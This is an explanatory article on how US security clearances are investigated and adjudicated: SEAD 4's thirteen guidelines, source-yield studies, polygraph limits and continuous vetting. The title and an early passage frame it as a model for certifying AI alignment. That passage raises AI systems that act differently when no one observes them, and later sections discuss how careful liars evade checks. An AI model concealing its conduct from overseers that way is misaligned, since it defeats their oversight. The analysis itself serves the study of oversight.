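# Adjudicative guidelines and the whole-person concept in US security clearance decisions, and their use as a model for certifying AI alignment

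## Security clearances and how they are decided

A security clearance is a formal finding by a US government agency that a person may have access to classified information. Officials call this finding national security eligibility. It also covers people in sensitive positions, who could do material harm to national security even if they never handle classified information. A trained official called an adjudicator reads a file about a person they don't know and decides, yes or no, whether that person will stay loyal and protect what the government entrusts to them.

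The file covers debts, relatives, old offences, past jobs and statements from references. None of it measures loyalty, because there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators, as the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) acknowledges. This directive, which practitioners call SEAD 4, sets the criteria for the whole executive branch. Adjudicators look for negative indicators and for facts that mitigate them, then form one overall judgment of the person.

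People who want to certify AI systems as aligned face a similar problem. An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct match what its developers and overseers intend, including when nobody is observing it. Researchers have not shown that any measurement tracks alignment, so a certifier would have to decide yes or no on indirect evidence, as clearance officials have done with people for some seventy years.

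### Levels, and who needs a clearance

Classified information has three levels, based on the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Clearances have the same three levels, though the Department of Energy, which guards nuclear weapons data, calls its clearances L and Q. Some people with Top Secret clearances also have access to compartments, chiefly sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which protects intelligence sources and methods. A compartment further restricts who can see the information but is not a fourth level.

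To see classified material, a person with eligibility must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a reason to see that particular material, which officials call a need to know.

The clearance level determines how deeply investigators look. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes the three tiers of the reform now under way. The low tier is for low-risk, nonsensitive jobs and for building passes. The moderate tier covers Confidential, Secret and L, and the high tier covers Top Secret, SCI and Q. Agencies still report much of their workload under an older numbering, in which Tier 3 means a Secret case and Tier 5 a Top Secret one.

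Nearly everyone who needs classified information to work for or on behalf of the executive branch must go through the clearance process. This includes civil servants, soldiers, contractors, consultants, grantees, and some staff of Congress, the courts and state governments. The Security Executive Agent exempts the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and presidentially appointed federal judges.

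### The path of a case

Suppose a defense contractor hires an engineer to work on a Secret program. Her employer has to sponsor her for a clearance, because she cannot apply on her own. She fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about her homes, jobs, family, foreign contacts, money, drug use and police record. GAO calls this phase initiation. The rest of the process depends on her candor, and a deliberate falsehood on the form counts against her whatever she was trying to hide.

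Investigators then verify her answers by checking records and interviewing people. They report what they find but don't decide the case. Her investigators work for the Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which performs about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, by GAO's count. About two dozen other agencies also investigate, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the State Department.

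An adjudicator then reads the results against thirteen guidelines, each covering one area of concern, such as foreign influence or finances. For contractor employees like the engineer, the adjudicators also belong to DCSA, but in a different branch. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees. If another agency has already cleared her, officials may look up and accept that decision instead, a practice called reciprocity. The adjudicator can approve her, approve her with a warning, recommend approval with a recorded exception, or move to deny. Every decision goes into a government database, and the agency that made it stays responsible for it.

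Ninety-eight percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to Perry Russell-Hunter, director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), whose administrative judges hear contested cases. He gave the figure to NISPPAC (2026), the advisory committee in which agencies and cleared contractors discuss industrial security. When the government intends to refuse someone a clearance, it must explain why in a Statement of Reasons, which DOHA's lawyers review before it is sent. Over the previous year they had reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate. That error rate is fairly high for documents that trained officials had thought ready to send. The lawyers' review covers only proposed refusals, not approvals.

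If the engineer contests the Statement of Reasons, she can take her case to a judge at DOHA, which answers to the Defense Department's General Counsel and is separate from DCSA. Until February 2026, DCSA itself held the hearings for soldiers and civilian employees. In the *Legal Determination* (2026) of the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, General Counsel Earl Matthews ordered DCSA to stop and to send all such cases to DOHA. He argued that a 1995 executive order entitles these people to appear before an authority other than the body that investigated them, which is DCSA. He added that DCSA had not been letting people bring lawyers or witnesses as the rules required, and he declared void every decision that rested on one of its hearings.

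Clearance holders remain subject to review after a favorable decision. The government used to reinvestigate them every few years. Smith (2026) reported in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that DCSA has dropped those reinvestigations for contractor personnel in favor of automated record checks, with a new questionnaire every five years.

### Who sets the rules

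More than a hundred departments and agencies take part in this process, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sets the rules for all of them as Security Executive Agent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traced the DNI's authority over questionnaires, polygraph policy and reporting requirements to a directive that took effect in March 2012. The DNI's office (ODNI) sends teams to about thirty agencies or parts of agencies a year to read manuals and case files, and it collects quarterly statistics from every agency that does national security vetting.

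A second body, the Performance Accountability Council, is responsible to the President for ensuring that reforms to the system are carried out, according to ODNI's *Security Executive Agent*. Its principal members are the DNI, the Director of the Office of Personnel Management, a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget, and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security.

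Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is now the DNI and therefore the Security Executive Agent. The Senate confirmed him on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). He took over an office in the middle of deep cuts. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, set out in August 2025 to shrink the staff by nearly half, and MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence* reports four more rounds of layoffs under the acting director who followed her. It is unclear how many of the people who oversee clearances have left.

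### From the 1953 order to SEAD 4

The modern system goes back to Executive Order 10450, which President Eisenhower signed in 1953. It required agencies to investigate their civilian employees and to keep only those whose employment was clearly consistent with national security. Its criteria included treason, subversive associations, drunkenness, drug addiction and "sexual perversion", and agencies used the last of these to dismiss gay men and lesbians in large numbers. Under SEAD 4 the government does not discriminate on the basis of sexual orientation. Officials once treated being gay as an obvious sign of unreliability, and other lists of warning signs that rest on the common sense of their time may contain similar mistakes.

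In 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12968, which set a single standard for access to classified information. It also required agencies to explain each denial in writing and let the person reply. Common guidelines for applying the standard followed in 1997. They were less prescriptive than the rules they replaced, so they left more of each decision to the adjudicator.

The White House's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information*, the 2005 revision, gave a reason for that choice: "the nature and complexity of human behavior" limited the drafters' ability to set specific thresholds for action. They could not say how much debt or how many arrests should lead to a denial, so they called for an overall common-sense judgment instead. Much of the argument for the present design rests on this claim about human behavior, for which the drafters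 offered no data. SEAD 4 omits the claim from the corresponding paragraph but keeps the common-sense judgment.

The intelligence agencies had adopted a slightly different set of guidelines for SCI, with its own text on foreign preference. Soon afterwards, ODNI began an eight-year review of both versions. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, the DNI signed SEAD 4 on 10 December 2016. It took effect 180 days later, on 8 June 2017. The directive replaced both sets of guidelines and extended the common criteria to sensitive positions. The Department of Energy later added it to its own regulations as an appendix and deleted the old references to the 1953 order.

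SEAD 4 appears to be still in force and unamended in October 2026. Federal News Network's *What the executive order on marijuana reclassification means for security clearance holders* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, treated it as current in February. At NISPPAC's March meeting, a questioner mentioned "SEAD 4 mitigation" while asking about reporting duties.

### How many people, and how long it takes

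About 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or for a sensitive position on 1 October 2022, the latest date for which GAO's December 2025 audit gave a total. About 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. The total includes people who were eligible but did not have access to classified information at the time.

Processing times are harder to state because the official statistics have been wrong for years. GAO used individual case records to recalculate 305 statistics that seven agencies were required to report to ODNI for one quarter of fiscal year 2024. It found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, together 63 percent of the total. Of the 42 statistics on timeliness, 36 were inaccurate. The seven agencies were not a random sample, but together they report on more than 90 percent of all cleared people.

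Most of the timeliness errors had one cause. ODNI's guidance was to exclude the slowest tenth of cases, measured from start to finish, and then average each phase over the rest. DCSA also excluded the slowest tenth within each phase. A case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication could count toward the investigation average but not the adjudication average. This made every phase look faster than it was. For the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, the method gave an average initiation time of 28 days instead of the correct 36. It also showed the Defense Department meeting a goal for contractor cases that it had missed. DCSA had been calculating this way since fiscal year 2020. Because it handles nearly all investigations, the error affected 95 percent of the clearances the government completed, and much of what Congress and the public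 heard about speed between 2020 and 2024 was too favorable.

DCSA told GAO that it had corrected the method starting with the first quarter of fiscal year 2025. According to charts it presented to NISPPAC in March 2026, an initial Top Secret clearance in industry took an average of 239 days in that quarter and 241 in the next, or about eight months. These are probably the best public figures for contractors, but they still exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Cases that require an adjudicator to do real weighing are probably over-represented in that tenth, so the eight-month average describes the easier part of the caseload. ODNI also counts time only from when the applicant submits the form. New goals that took effect in fiscal year 2026 cover all cases.

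Delays in the clearance process have recently shifted from investigation to adjudication. DCSA worked through a large backlog of investigations, which sent more finished cases to adjudicators than they could keep up with. By March 2026 the adjudication backlog was about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases, and contractors were complaining of rising adjudication times. DCSA is trying to speed up investigations further with software. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a DCSA official who described using AI "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The claim that AI is cutting background checks to hours comes from the agency itself, and its charts from three months earlier still showed initial clearances taking months.

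These statistics all concern speed and volume. GAO added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programs in January 2018, partly because the government had no measures of investigation quality.

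## Collecting and checking the evidence

Researchers can learn something about the quality of investigations by counting how often each source turns up adverse information. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center, has made several such counts. Carney (1996), in *SSBI Source Yield*, reported what five experienced adjudicators found when they read files at four agencies, including the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. The files came from first-time investigations of the kind agencies then ran for Top Secret access, and all concerned people aged 28 or older with at least one security issue, such as unpaid debts or drug use. In 81 percent of the 1,028 cases, the applicants themselves had supplied information about the issue, either on the questionnaire or in an interview.

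This percentage covers only the issues that someone found. An applicant who hid an issue from every source appeared to have none and never entered the sample, so the study cannot show how much applicants conceal.

### The questionnaire

The questionnaire gives investigators the applicant's own account of her life, along with the names, addresses and dates they need to check it. For the engineer in the earlier example, they can compare the jobs she lists with her employers' files, and her answers about money with a credit report. If she denies having used drugs in private, they have much less to check her answer against. Investigators also use the form to decide where to look, so if she leaves out a town where she was once arrested, they may never contact that town's police.

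In Carney's sample, the form alone revealed an issue in 60 percent of cases, close to the 57 percent in a similar study from 1990. The government is now replacing the form. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire with simpler questions will replace three forms that are more than thirty years old. DCSA began a small rollout in April 2026, and the government collected just over 300 of the new forms that quarter.

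### Records

Record checks supply evidence that does not depend on the applicant's honesty. They work best for events that a third party records with a date, such as a bankruptcy, an arrest or a dismissal. The table shows the yield of each source other than the applicant in Carney's cases. The last column counts only issues that the applicant had not disclosed, so it better indicates how well a source catches concealment.

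| Source | Cases in which investigators used it | Gave any information about an issue | Gave issue information the applicant had not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former spouses | 163 | 62% | 12.3% |
| Medical records | 219 | 64% | 7.3% |
| Financial records | 987 | 29% | 7.2% |
| Employment interviews | 1,005 | 24% | 5.6% |
| Medical interviews | 178 | 60% | 5.6% |
| References found by investigators | 963 | 18% | 4.2% |
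| Relatives | 204 | 53% | 3.9% |
| Employment records | 970 | 14% | 3.8% |
| Local police and courts | 1,001 | 30% | 3.3% |
| References named by the applicant | 928 | 15% | 3.2% |
| Neighbors | 983 | 10% | 2.3% |
| FBI name check | 1,008 | 9% | 1.2% |
| FBI fingerprint check | 1,004 | 8% | 0.7% |

Financial records did best among the routine record checks. Birth, residence and education records, which the table leaves out, revealed nothing that applicants had not already disclosed. They may still be worth checking, because an applicant who expects investigators to confirm her degree has a reason not to invent one. A count of discoveries does not include the lies that the expectation of a check prevented.

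Records can also mislead. *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* (Kramer, Crawford and Richmond, 2005) describes a file in which a police check returned an assault arrest in Arizona that clearly belonged to somebody else. Even accurate records seldom show why something happened. A credit report can show that a man stopped paying his bills, but not whether he had lost his job or had been gambling.

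How far back investigators look matters most when the applicant has not disclosed the issue. Carney's study was meant to help officials choose between a seven-year and a ten-year search. Seven years was enough to reveal the issue in 97.6 percent of all cases, but mostly because applicants had disclosed so much themselves. In the 187 cases where the applicant had not disclosed the issue, seven years was enough in only 86.6 percent, and in 14 of the 187 the issue emerged only with the tenth year.

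Investigators sometimes cannot get all the required coverage. An agency may still approve the person, but the Security Executive Agent requires it to record the approval as a deviation, one of the formal exceptions. The requirement applies if six months or more of the most recent five years went entirely unexamined, or if a whole component is missing, such as the financial review or the applicant interview.

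### Interviews

An investigator who interviews the applicant can ask about gaps, press on vague answers and let her add what she left out. In 21 percent of Carney's cases, the interview revealed an issue that was not on the form. The applicant is still the source, though. Investigators can check new facts she gives them, but they often can't check her account of why something happened or her promise that it won't happen again.

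Other people can contradict her, if they know enough and are willing to talk. References she names tend to be friendly, so investigators also look for people she did not name. These did only slightly better in Carney's count, at 4.2 percent against 3.2 percent for the references she named. Both kinds mostly confirmed what investigators already had, and gave proof of an issue in only 2 or 3 percent of cases.

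Former spouses revealed undisclosed issues far more often than anyone else. They know a great deal, and some have a grudge. In another of the files that Kramer and colleagues described, a woman alleged in divorce records that her husband drank heavily and was violent. He told the investigator that he had four or five beers once a week, that she was an alcoholic's daughter who thought any drinking excessive, and that the only violence came from his attempts to discipline a difficult son. An investigator can report both accounts but has little means of deciding between them without a police report or another witness.

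Interviewing references and neighbors takes up a lot of investigators' time, so PERSEREC asked whether every case needs those interviews, starting with reinvestigations of people who already had Top Secret access. A 2001 review covered 4,721 files at four agencies. Depending on the agency, the questionnaire, the interview with the clearance holder, and the credit report together flagged 87 to 95 percent of the cases that contained any issue and 92 to 100 percent of those in which the agency took action.

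PERSEREC therefore proposed a reinvestigation in two phases, which it compared to medical screening. Investigators would first use every source except references, neighbors and residence records. They would turn to those only if the first phase turned up a possible security concern. The Defense Security Service (DSS), a forerunner of DCSA, used this method for a year. It completed 15,668 reinvestigations and extended 15 percent of them to the second phase.

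To find out what the shorter investigations had missed, DSS took a random sample of 391 of them, reopened the cases and contacted the references and neighbors after all. In 387 cases these sources added nothing relevant. The other four produced fairly minor information:

- a marriage to a British citizen, and continued contact with a former nanny in Latvia;
- a neighbor's impression that someone might be behind on his bills, perhaps because of a mix-up in the mail;
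- a remark that someone spent a lot of money;
- a secondhand report that someone had attended an alcohol program in Japan.

A miss rate of 1 percent would mean about 136 such cases among all those DSS did not extend that year. PERSEREC estimated that the method saved 22 percent of the resources that the reinvestigations would otherwise have needed. That looks like a good trade. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) began offering agencies a phased reinvestigation in October 2005.

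However, the study provides little evidence about first-time applicants, because everyone in it had already passed at least one full investigation. It also compared sources only with one another, so someone who had hidden a problem from all of them would have counted as having no issues. What counted as an issue was also partly a matter of opinion. Two veteran investigators reread 214 cases that DSS had extended and thought 42 of them contained nothing to justify extending them.

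### Medical opinion

When a case involves someone's mental health, the Security Executive Agent tells adjudicators to consult a qualified professional whom the government employs or approves, and to ask for an opinion that includes a prognosis. A finding that a condition may impair judgment raises a concern, but a recent finding that the condition is under control and unlikely to return can mitigate that concern. Adjudicators may have a concern without a formal diagnosis, but they may not hold counseling alone against someone.

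A second professional can review the diagnosis, and treatment records can confirm that the patient attended appointments. Nobody can verify the prognosis at the time of the decision, because it is a prediction. The clinician also depends on what the patient says. Medical sources had high yields in Carney's table, but investigators used them in only about a fifth of cases. Those cases presumably already contained some sign of a medical issue, so the yields would be lower if investigators questioned every applicant's doctor.

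One file from the DSS study shows how little investigators can sometimes establish. The clearance holder had reported counseling for marital problems only, but a reference said that the counseling was for depression and that the person was taking Prozac. Kramer and colleagues could not tell which account was right.

### The polygraph

Some agencies also require a polygraph test, which records bodily responses such as breathing, sweating and pulse while an examiner asks questions. No known response is unique to lying, so an honest person who is frightened or angry can produce the same chart as a liar.

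Under SEAD 4, agencies may not take adverse action "solely on the basis of polygraph examination technical calls", meaning the examiner's reading of the charts. They need significant information from another source, usually the applicant. An examiner who sees a strong reaction to a question about drugs can ask about it, and if the applicant admits to drug use, adjudicators can act on the admission.

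Polygraph sessions can matter a great deal. Carney's team looked more closely at 177 cases in which sources other than the questionnaire and the ordinary interview had brought out the issue. Forty-five of those people were refused a clearance or resigned over security issues. Only 25 of the 45 remained when Carney excluded cases in which the polygraph was the significant source. Under SEAD 4, an agency could refuse the other 20 only on the basis of what they said or what investigators then discovered.

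A strong reaction on a polygraph test, without an admission, is not enough for the agency to deny an applicant a clearance. Refusing to take a required test is riskier because the agency can treat that as a failure to cooperate.

### Why candor carries so much weight

Most of this evidence starts with the applicant. SEAD 4 describes the process as "predicated upon individuals providing relevant information" about their background and character. Guideline E, on personal conduct, uses unusually strict language to protect this source of information. Most of the conditions in the guidelines "may be disqualifying", but refusing to cooperate without reasonable cause, or refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers, will normally result in an unfavorable decision.

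Deliberately falsifying or omitting relevant facts is a disqualifying condition in its own right, as is misleading an employer, an investigator or a clinician whose opinion will bear on the case. A lie about an old debt raises doubts about everything else on the form, even if the debt itself would have been easy to explain.

The main way to mitigate the concern raised by a falsehood is to correct it promptly and in good faith, before being confronted with the facts. If a person admits the falsehood only after an investigator has shown her the credit report, the admission proves much less, because she has nothing left to gain by denying it. The guideline also allows for people who withheld something on the advice of a lawyer or a security official, provided they cooperated fully once they learned of the requirement.

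These rules rest on a sound inference. An applicant who lied where investigators could check may well have lied where they couldn't, since the same person gave all the answers. To see how strong this inference can be, suppose that 5 percent of applicants are willing to falsify their answers and lie about their debts half the time, while 2 percent of honest applicants misstate their debts by mistake. When a credit report contradicts an applicant, the probability that she is willing to falsify her answers rises from 5 percent to about 57 percent.

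A clean check has a much weaker effect. On the same assumptions, if the credit report agrees with her, the probability falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. If falsifiers know what a credit report contains and lie only about things that leave no record, the probability stays at about 5 percent. The method catches only lies that some record or witness contradicts. It works well against careless or impulsive liars but badly against careful ones, who are presumably the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to place.

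The inference also requires a judgment about intent. One clearance holder in the DSS study had denied having any debts more than 180 days overdue, but his credit report listed two recent unpaid accounts totaling $1,060. PERSEREC's evaluators called this falsification. DSS had seen the same report and had not thought the case worth extending. The holder may have lied, forgotten the accounts, or misunderstood the question.

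Dishonesty on one subject also does not always carry over to another. The Security Executive Agent claims only that falsification "may be predictive" of how someone will protect national security. A person could lie about a debt out of embarrassment and still keep secrets faithfully. The government still has a separate reason to want the debt disclosed, because others could pressure her by threatening to expose it. That threat loses most of its force once the government knows about the debt.

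### Checks after approval

Clearance holders must keep reporting on themselves under a separate directive, SEAD 3. Their duties include reporting foreign travel, which NISPPAC (2022) told contractors to start entering in a Defense Department database by 24 August of that year. SEAD 4 makes it a disqualifying condition to conceal associations with foreigners, a foreign passport, or outside activities when a person was required to report them. Investigators can compare reported travel with passport stamps and tickets, but it is much harder to discover a friendship that someone chose not to mention.

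When adverse information does emerge about a person who already has a clearance, the Security Executive Agent gives adjudicators six questions to consider:

1. Did the person report it voluntarily?
2. Did she answer questions about it truthfully and completely?
3. Did she seek help and follow professional guidance, where that was appropriate?
4. Has she resolved the concern, or does she seem likely to?
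5. Has her behavior changed for the better?
6. Should the agency suspend her eligibility until it has decided the case?

The first two concern candor, so a clearance holder who reports her own drunk-driving arrest starts in a better position than one whose arrest turns up in a database.

The government used to reinvestigate people with Secret clearances every ten years and those with Top Secret clearances every five, according to the Department of Defense. Automated record checks, which officials call continuous vetting, replace these reinvestigations. PERSEREC's *Past Achievements* describes a pilot system that used details from a person's questionnaire to search more than 40 government and commercial databases. In the present system, a match that may be of concern produces an alert, which staff review. By October 2021, DCSA had enrolled all the Defense Department's clearance holders, about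 3.6 million people.

In May, DCSA (2026) announced the end of reinvestigations for contractor personnel. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2022) already contained that rule, along with the requirement for a questionnaire every five years at every clearance level. The new text, *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), mainly changed how the five years are counted. They now run from the person's last questionnaire instead of from enrollment or the last investigation. DCSA made a larger change at the end of June, when it stopped offering reinvestigations to agencies generally, with a few exceptions. By then few agencies wanted them. According to the Performance Accountability Council, agencies had scheduled 73 that quarter, compared with 7,716 five quarters earlier.

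Continuous vetting has a clear advantage for anything that leaves a record. An arrest that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now produce an alert soon after it happens. But DCSA acknowledged in 2022 that putting off reinvestigations had meant "far fewer subject and employment interviews". PERSEREC's research does not support that reduction. It found that agencies could usually do without references and neighbors, but that the interview with the clearance holder was among the three most productive sources. Automated checks provide no chance for follow-up questions, and they miss anything that isn't in a database. A questionnaire every five years fills some of these gaps, but only if people answer it honestly.

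The government has published little showing how well the new system works. At a NISPPAC meeting on 2 September 2026, a security executive from the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that she asked DCSA for expected processing times and a bigger role for company security officers in resolving alerts. DCSA replied that it was gathering more information on how it handles alerts and that it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. ClearanceJobs made a similar complaint that month, asking how many alerts the system generates and how quickly officials resolve them.

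The Department of Homeland Security said at the meeting that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It had rated 92 percent of them low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, which means some 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months. Follow-up work on such alerts is one reason DCSA's stock of open investigations grew from 101,000 to 121,000 between the second and third quarters of fiscal year 2026, after more than a year of decline. In its report on the third quarter, the Performance Accountability Council rated progress on risk management "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting.

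The contractors ask mostly about delay, which costs them money. Judging whether continuous vetting protects secrets would require other figures, such as how many alerts lead to a revoked clearance and how often serious misconduct is discovered without a prior alert.

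## The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators apply thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M. Each opens with a paragraph called "The Concern", which explains why a certain kind of fact matters to national security. It then lists conditions that may disqualify a person, followed by conditions that may mitigate the concern.

Guideline K, for example, covers the handling of protected information. The concern is that someone who has broken the rules for protecting information may break them again. One disqualifying condition is keeping protected information in an unauthorized place. If the engineer from the earlier example once took a classified document home by accident and reported it promptly, the adjudicator can treat the concern as mitigated, provided that nobody else appears to have seen the document and the incident doesn't suggest a pattern.

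In all, the Security Executive Agent lists 81 disqualifying conditions and 64 mitigating ones. The lists are not exhaustive, so an adjudicator may consider other facts. The conditions have no scores, so an adjudicator who finds two disqualifying conditions and one mitigating condition cannot calculate the result.

### Three kinds of inference

Each guideline relies on an inference from something in the file to a risk to secrets. SEAD 4 does not sort these inferences, but they fall into three kinds:

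- **Disloyalty or mishandling.** The person has already acted against the United States or misused protected information, or something close to it.
- **Pressure.** Someone could threaten, tempt or manipulate the person into giving up secrets.
- **Unreliability.** The person has been careless, dishonest or impulsive in other parts of life, and may be so with secrets too.

| Guideline | Inference | Kind |
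|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Someone who supports acts against the country may not protect its secrets | Disloyalty |
| B. Foreign Influence | A foreign government could use relatives, friends or property abroad as leverage | Pressure; disloyalty |
| C. Foreign Preference | Someone who has favored another country may favor it again | Disloyalty |
| D. Sexual Behavior | Secret behavior invites blackmail; criminal or reckless behavior suggests poor judgment | Pressure; unreliability |
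| E. Personal Conduct | Someone who lies or breaks rules may do so with secrets | Unreliability; pressure |
| F. Financial Considerations | Debt suggests poor self-control and creates a need for money; unexplained wealth may come from spying | All three |
| G. Alcohol Consumption | Heavy drinking weakens judgment and self-control | Unreliability |
| H. Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse | Drugs impair people, and illegal use suggests disregard for rules | Unreliability |
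| I. Psychological Conditions | Some conditions impair judgment or reliability | Unreliability |
| J. Criminal Conduct | Someone who broke the law may break security rules | Unreliability |
| K. Handling Protected Information | Someone who mishandled information may do so again | Mishandling |
| L. Outside Activities | Work for outside interests may conflict with security duties | Pressure |
| M. Use of Information Technology | Someone who misused computer systems may not protect them | Mishandling; unreliability |

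The inference from past mishandling is the most direct, because the past conduct closely resembles the conduct that the government fears. The inference about pressure doesn't require fault in the applicant, since a loyal person can have a brother in a country whose security service threatens families. The inference from unreliability is the least direct. It assumes that people who are careless with money or alcohol will also be careless with secrets, and the Security Executive Agent offers no data for that assumption.

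For *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense*, Carney and Marshall-Mies (2000) surveyed the officials who applied the 1997 guidelines. These officials used the guidelines on finances, crime, personal conduct, alcohol and drugs daily or weekly, and those on allegiance, security violations, outside activities and computer misuse once a quarter or less. In 1999, then, most of their daily work concerned ordinary misconduct rather than signs of disloyalty, though the mix may have changed since.

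### Allegiance and the absence of bad signs

The 1997 and 2005 versions of Guideline A opened by requiring "unquestioned allegiance". In 2017 the Security Executive Agent moved the loyalty requirement to the introduction and added a statement to Guideline A that there is no positive test for allegiance, only negative indicators.

Three conditions may disqualify a person under Guideline A:

- taking part in, supporting, training for or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition;
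- associating or sympathizing with people who commit or attempt such acts;
- associating or sympathizing with people or groups that use, threaten or advocate force or other illegal means for certain political ends, such as overthrowing a government or keeping officials from doing their jobs.

An adjudicator can discount these signs if the person didn't know about a group's unlawful aims and left when they learned of them, or if the involvement was humanitarian and legal. An adjudicator can also discount involvement that was brief and motivated by curiosity or academic interest, or that was so old or unusual that it is unlikely to recur. None of these conditions is evidence of loyalty. The list doesn't include twenty years of honorable military service, for example, although an adjudicator can consider it in the overall judgment.

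A person therefore passes Guideline A if the file contains no bad sign that still needs explaining. Such a clean file is better evidence of loyalty if disloyal people often leave signs that investigators can find. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 applicants are disloyal and investigators would find signs for 2 of those 10. The other 8 would pass with clean files. The government would be right about nearly everyone it approved, but mainly because so few applicants were disloyal. If investigators would find signs for 9 of the 10, a clean file would be much better evidence. Nobody knows what share of disloyal applicants investigators actually find, because the government cannot count the ones it never catches.

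What the adjudicator formally certifies is more modest than loyalty. She determines that the person is "an acceptable security risk".

The officials in the 2000 survey seem to have felt this difficulty. They rated the allegiance guideline as one of the two clearest of the thirteen, but it came eleventh for how well investigations supplied the information needed to apply it.

### Debt and money

Guideline F is more typical of the daily work, and it involves all three kinds of inference. People who don't pay their debts may lack self-control or judgment, or may be unwilling to follow rules. People who badly need money may be tempted to get it illegally. Someone with more money than her known income can explain may already be selling secrets. Financial trouble can also be a symptom of another problem, such as gambling, drug use or a mental health condition.

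Nine conditions may disqualify a person. Three concern debts: being unable to pay them, being unwilling to pay them, and a history of not meeting obligations. The Security Executive Agent lists inability and unwillingness separately because a person who can't pay needs money, while a person who can pay but won't shows how she treats her obligations. The other six are living beyond one's means, financial deception such as embezzlement or fraud, failing to file or pay taxes, unexplained wealth, borrowing to gamble, and hiding losses or family conflict caused by gambling.

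There are seven mitigating conditions, each of which weakens a particular inference and may leave another untouched.

| Mitigating condition | Inference it weakens | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was long ago or infrequent, or is unlikely to recur | Past irresponsibility will continue | Any debt still unpaid |
| The cause was largely beyond her control, such as job loss, illness or divorce, and she acted responsibly | The debt shows poor self-control | Her need for money |
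| She has had credible financial counseling, and the problem is clearly coming under control | The habits behind the debt will continue | Her need for money, for now |
| She began a good-faith effort to repay and is keeping to it | She is unwilling to meet her obligations | Her need for money, until she has repaid |
| She has a reasonable, documented basis for disputing the debt | She failed to meet an obligation | Nothing, if she is right |
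| Her wealth came from a legal source | The money came from crime or espionage | Nothing, if the proof is sound |
| She has arranged with the tax authority to file or pay, and is complying | She is unwilling to obey tax law | The earlier failure |

Most of these conditions concern the person's character, and few remove her need for money. If the engineer owes $60,000 after a long illness and is paying it off slowly, she has shown that she is responsible and has a good case for approval. But a foreign intelligence officer with cash to offer would care about how much she owes, whether or not the debt was her fault.

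The guideline's history may explain this. In 1997 the only stated concerns were that financially overextended people might commit crimes for money and that unexplained wealth often comes from crime. In 2005 the White House added concerns about self-control, judgment and respect for rules, and put them first. The 1997 list already excused people whose money troubles were beyond their control, which made little sense if the only worry was temptation but fits the concerns added in 2005.

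### Adding up weak evidence

Some files contain several minor problems, none serious enough for a denial under its own guideline. Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers these cases as well as candor. An adjudicator can rely on credible adverse information from several areas if, as a whole, it supports a finding of questionable judgment, unreliability or a similar trait. Another of the guideline's conditions covers conduct that no other guideline mentions, such as breaking a client's confidence, disruptive behavior at work, or seriously misusing an employer's time.

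Suppose the engineer has two debts that briefly went to collection, an old arrest for a bar fight, and a warning from a former employer about misusing work time. An adjudicator might reasonably forgive any one of these alone but deny her a clearance because of all three together.

Combining weak signs in this way is sound if they are independent. If a bad divorce led to the debts, the fight and the trouble at work, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The Security Executive Agent gives no rule for deciding whether weak signs are independent or how many are enough.

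The officials whom Carney and Marshall-Mies surveyed reported that more than 60 percent of cases with disqualifying facts involved several guidelines. They did not agree on what to do when several facts were borderline, though some suggested using the personal conduct guideline. That guideline had no catch-all provision in 1997 but had one by 2017.

### Fixed limits

Adjudicators have discretion over most of this, but they may not draw an adverse inference solely from sexual orientation or mental health counseling, even if they think the inference would be reasonable in a particular case. Counseling can even help an applicant, since voluntarily entering treatment, with a favorable prognosis, is one of the mitigating conditions for psychological problems.

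The word "solely" limits this protection. An adjudicator can't hold the engineer's visits to a psychiatrist against her, but can consider that she stopped taking medication she needs. Similarly, agencies may not discriminate by national origin, but under Guideline B they should consider which country an applicant's relatives live in. Many immigrants have relatives in the country they came from, so the two considerations may be hard to separate in practice.

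Congress set other limits in the Bond Amendment of January 2008. It forbids agency heads from granting or renewing a clearance for anyone who unlawfully uses a controlled substance or is an addict, and it allows no waiver. The Security Executive Agent has extended this rule to everyone who holds a sensitive position.

The amendment also contains three narrower bars, which apply only to SCI, special access programs and Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons information. They disqualify a person who:

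- was convicted in a US court, received a sentence of more than a year and served at least a year of it;
- left the armed forces under dishonorable conditions;
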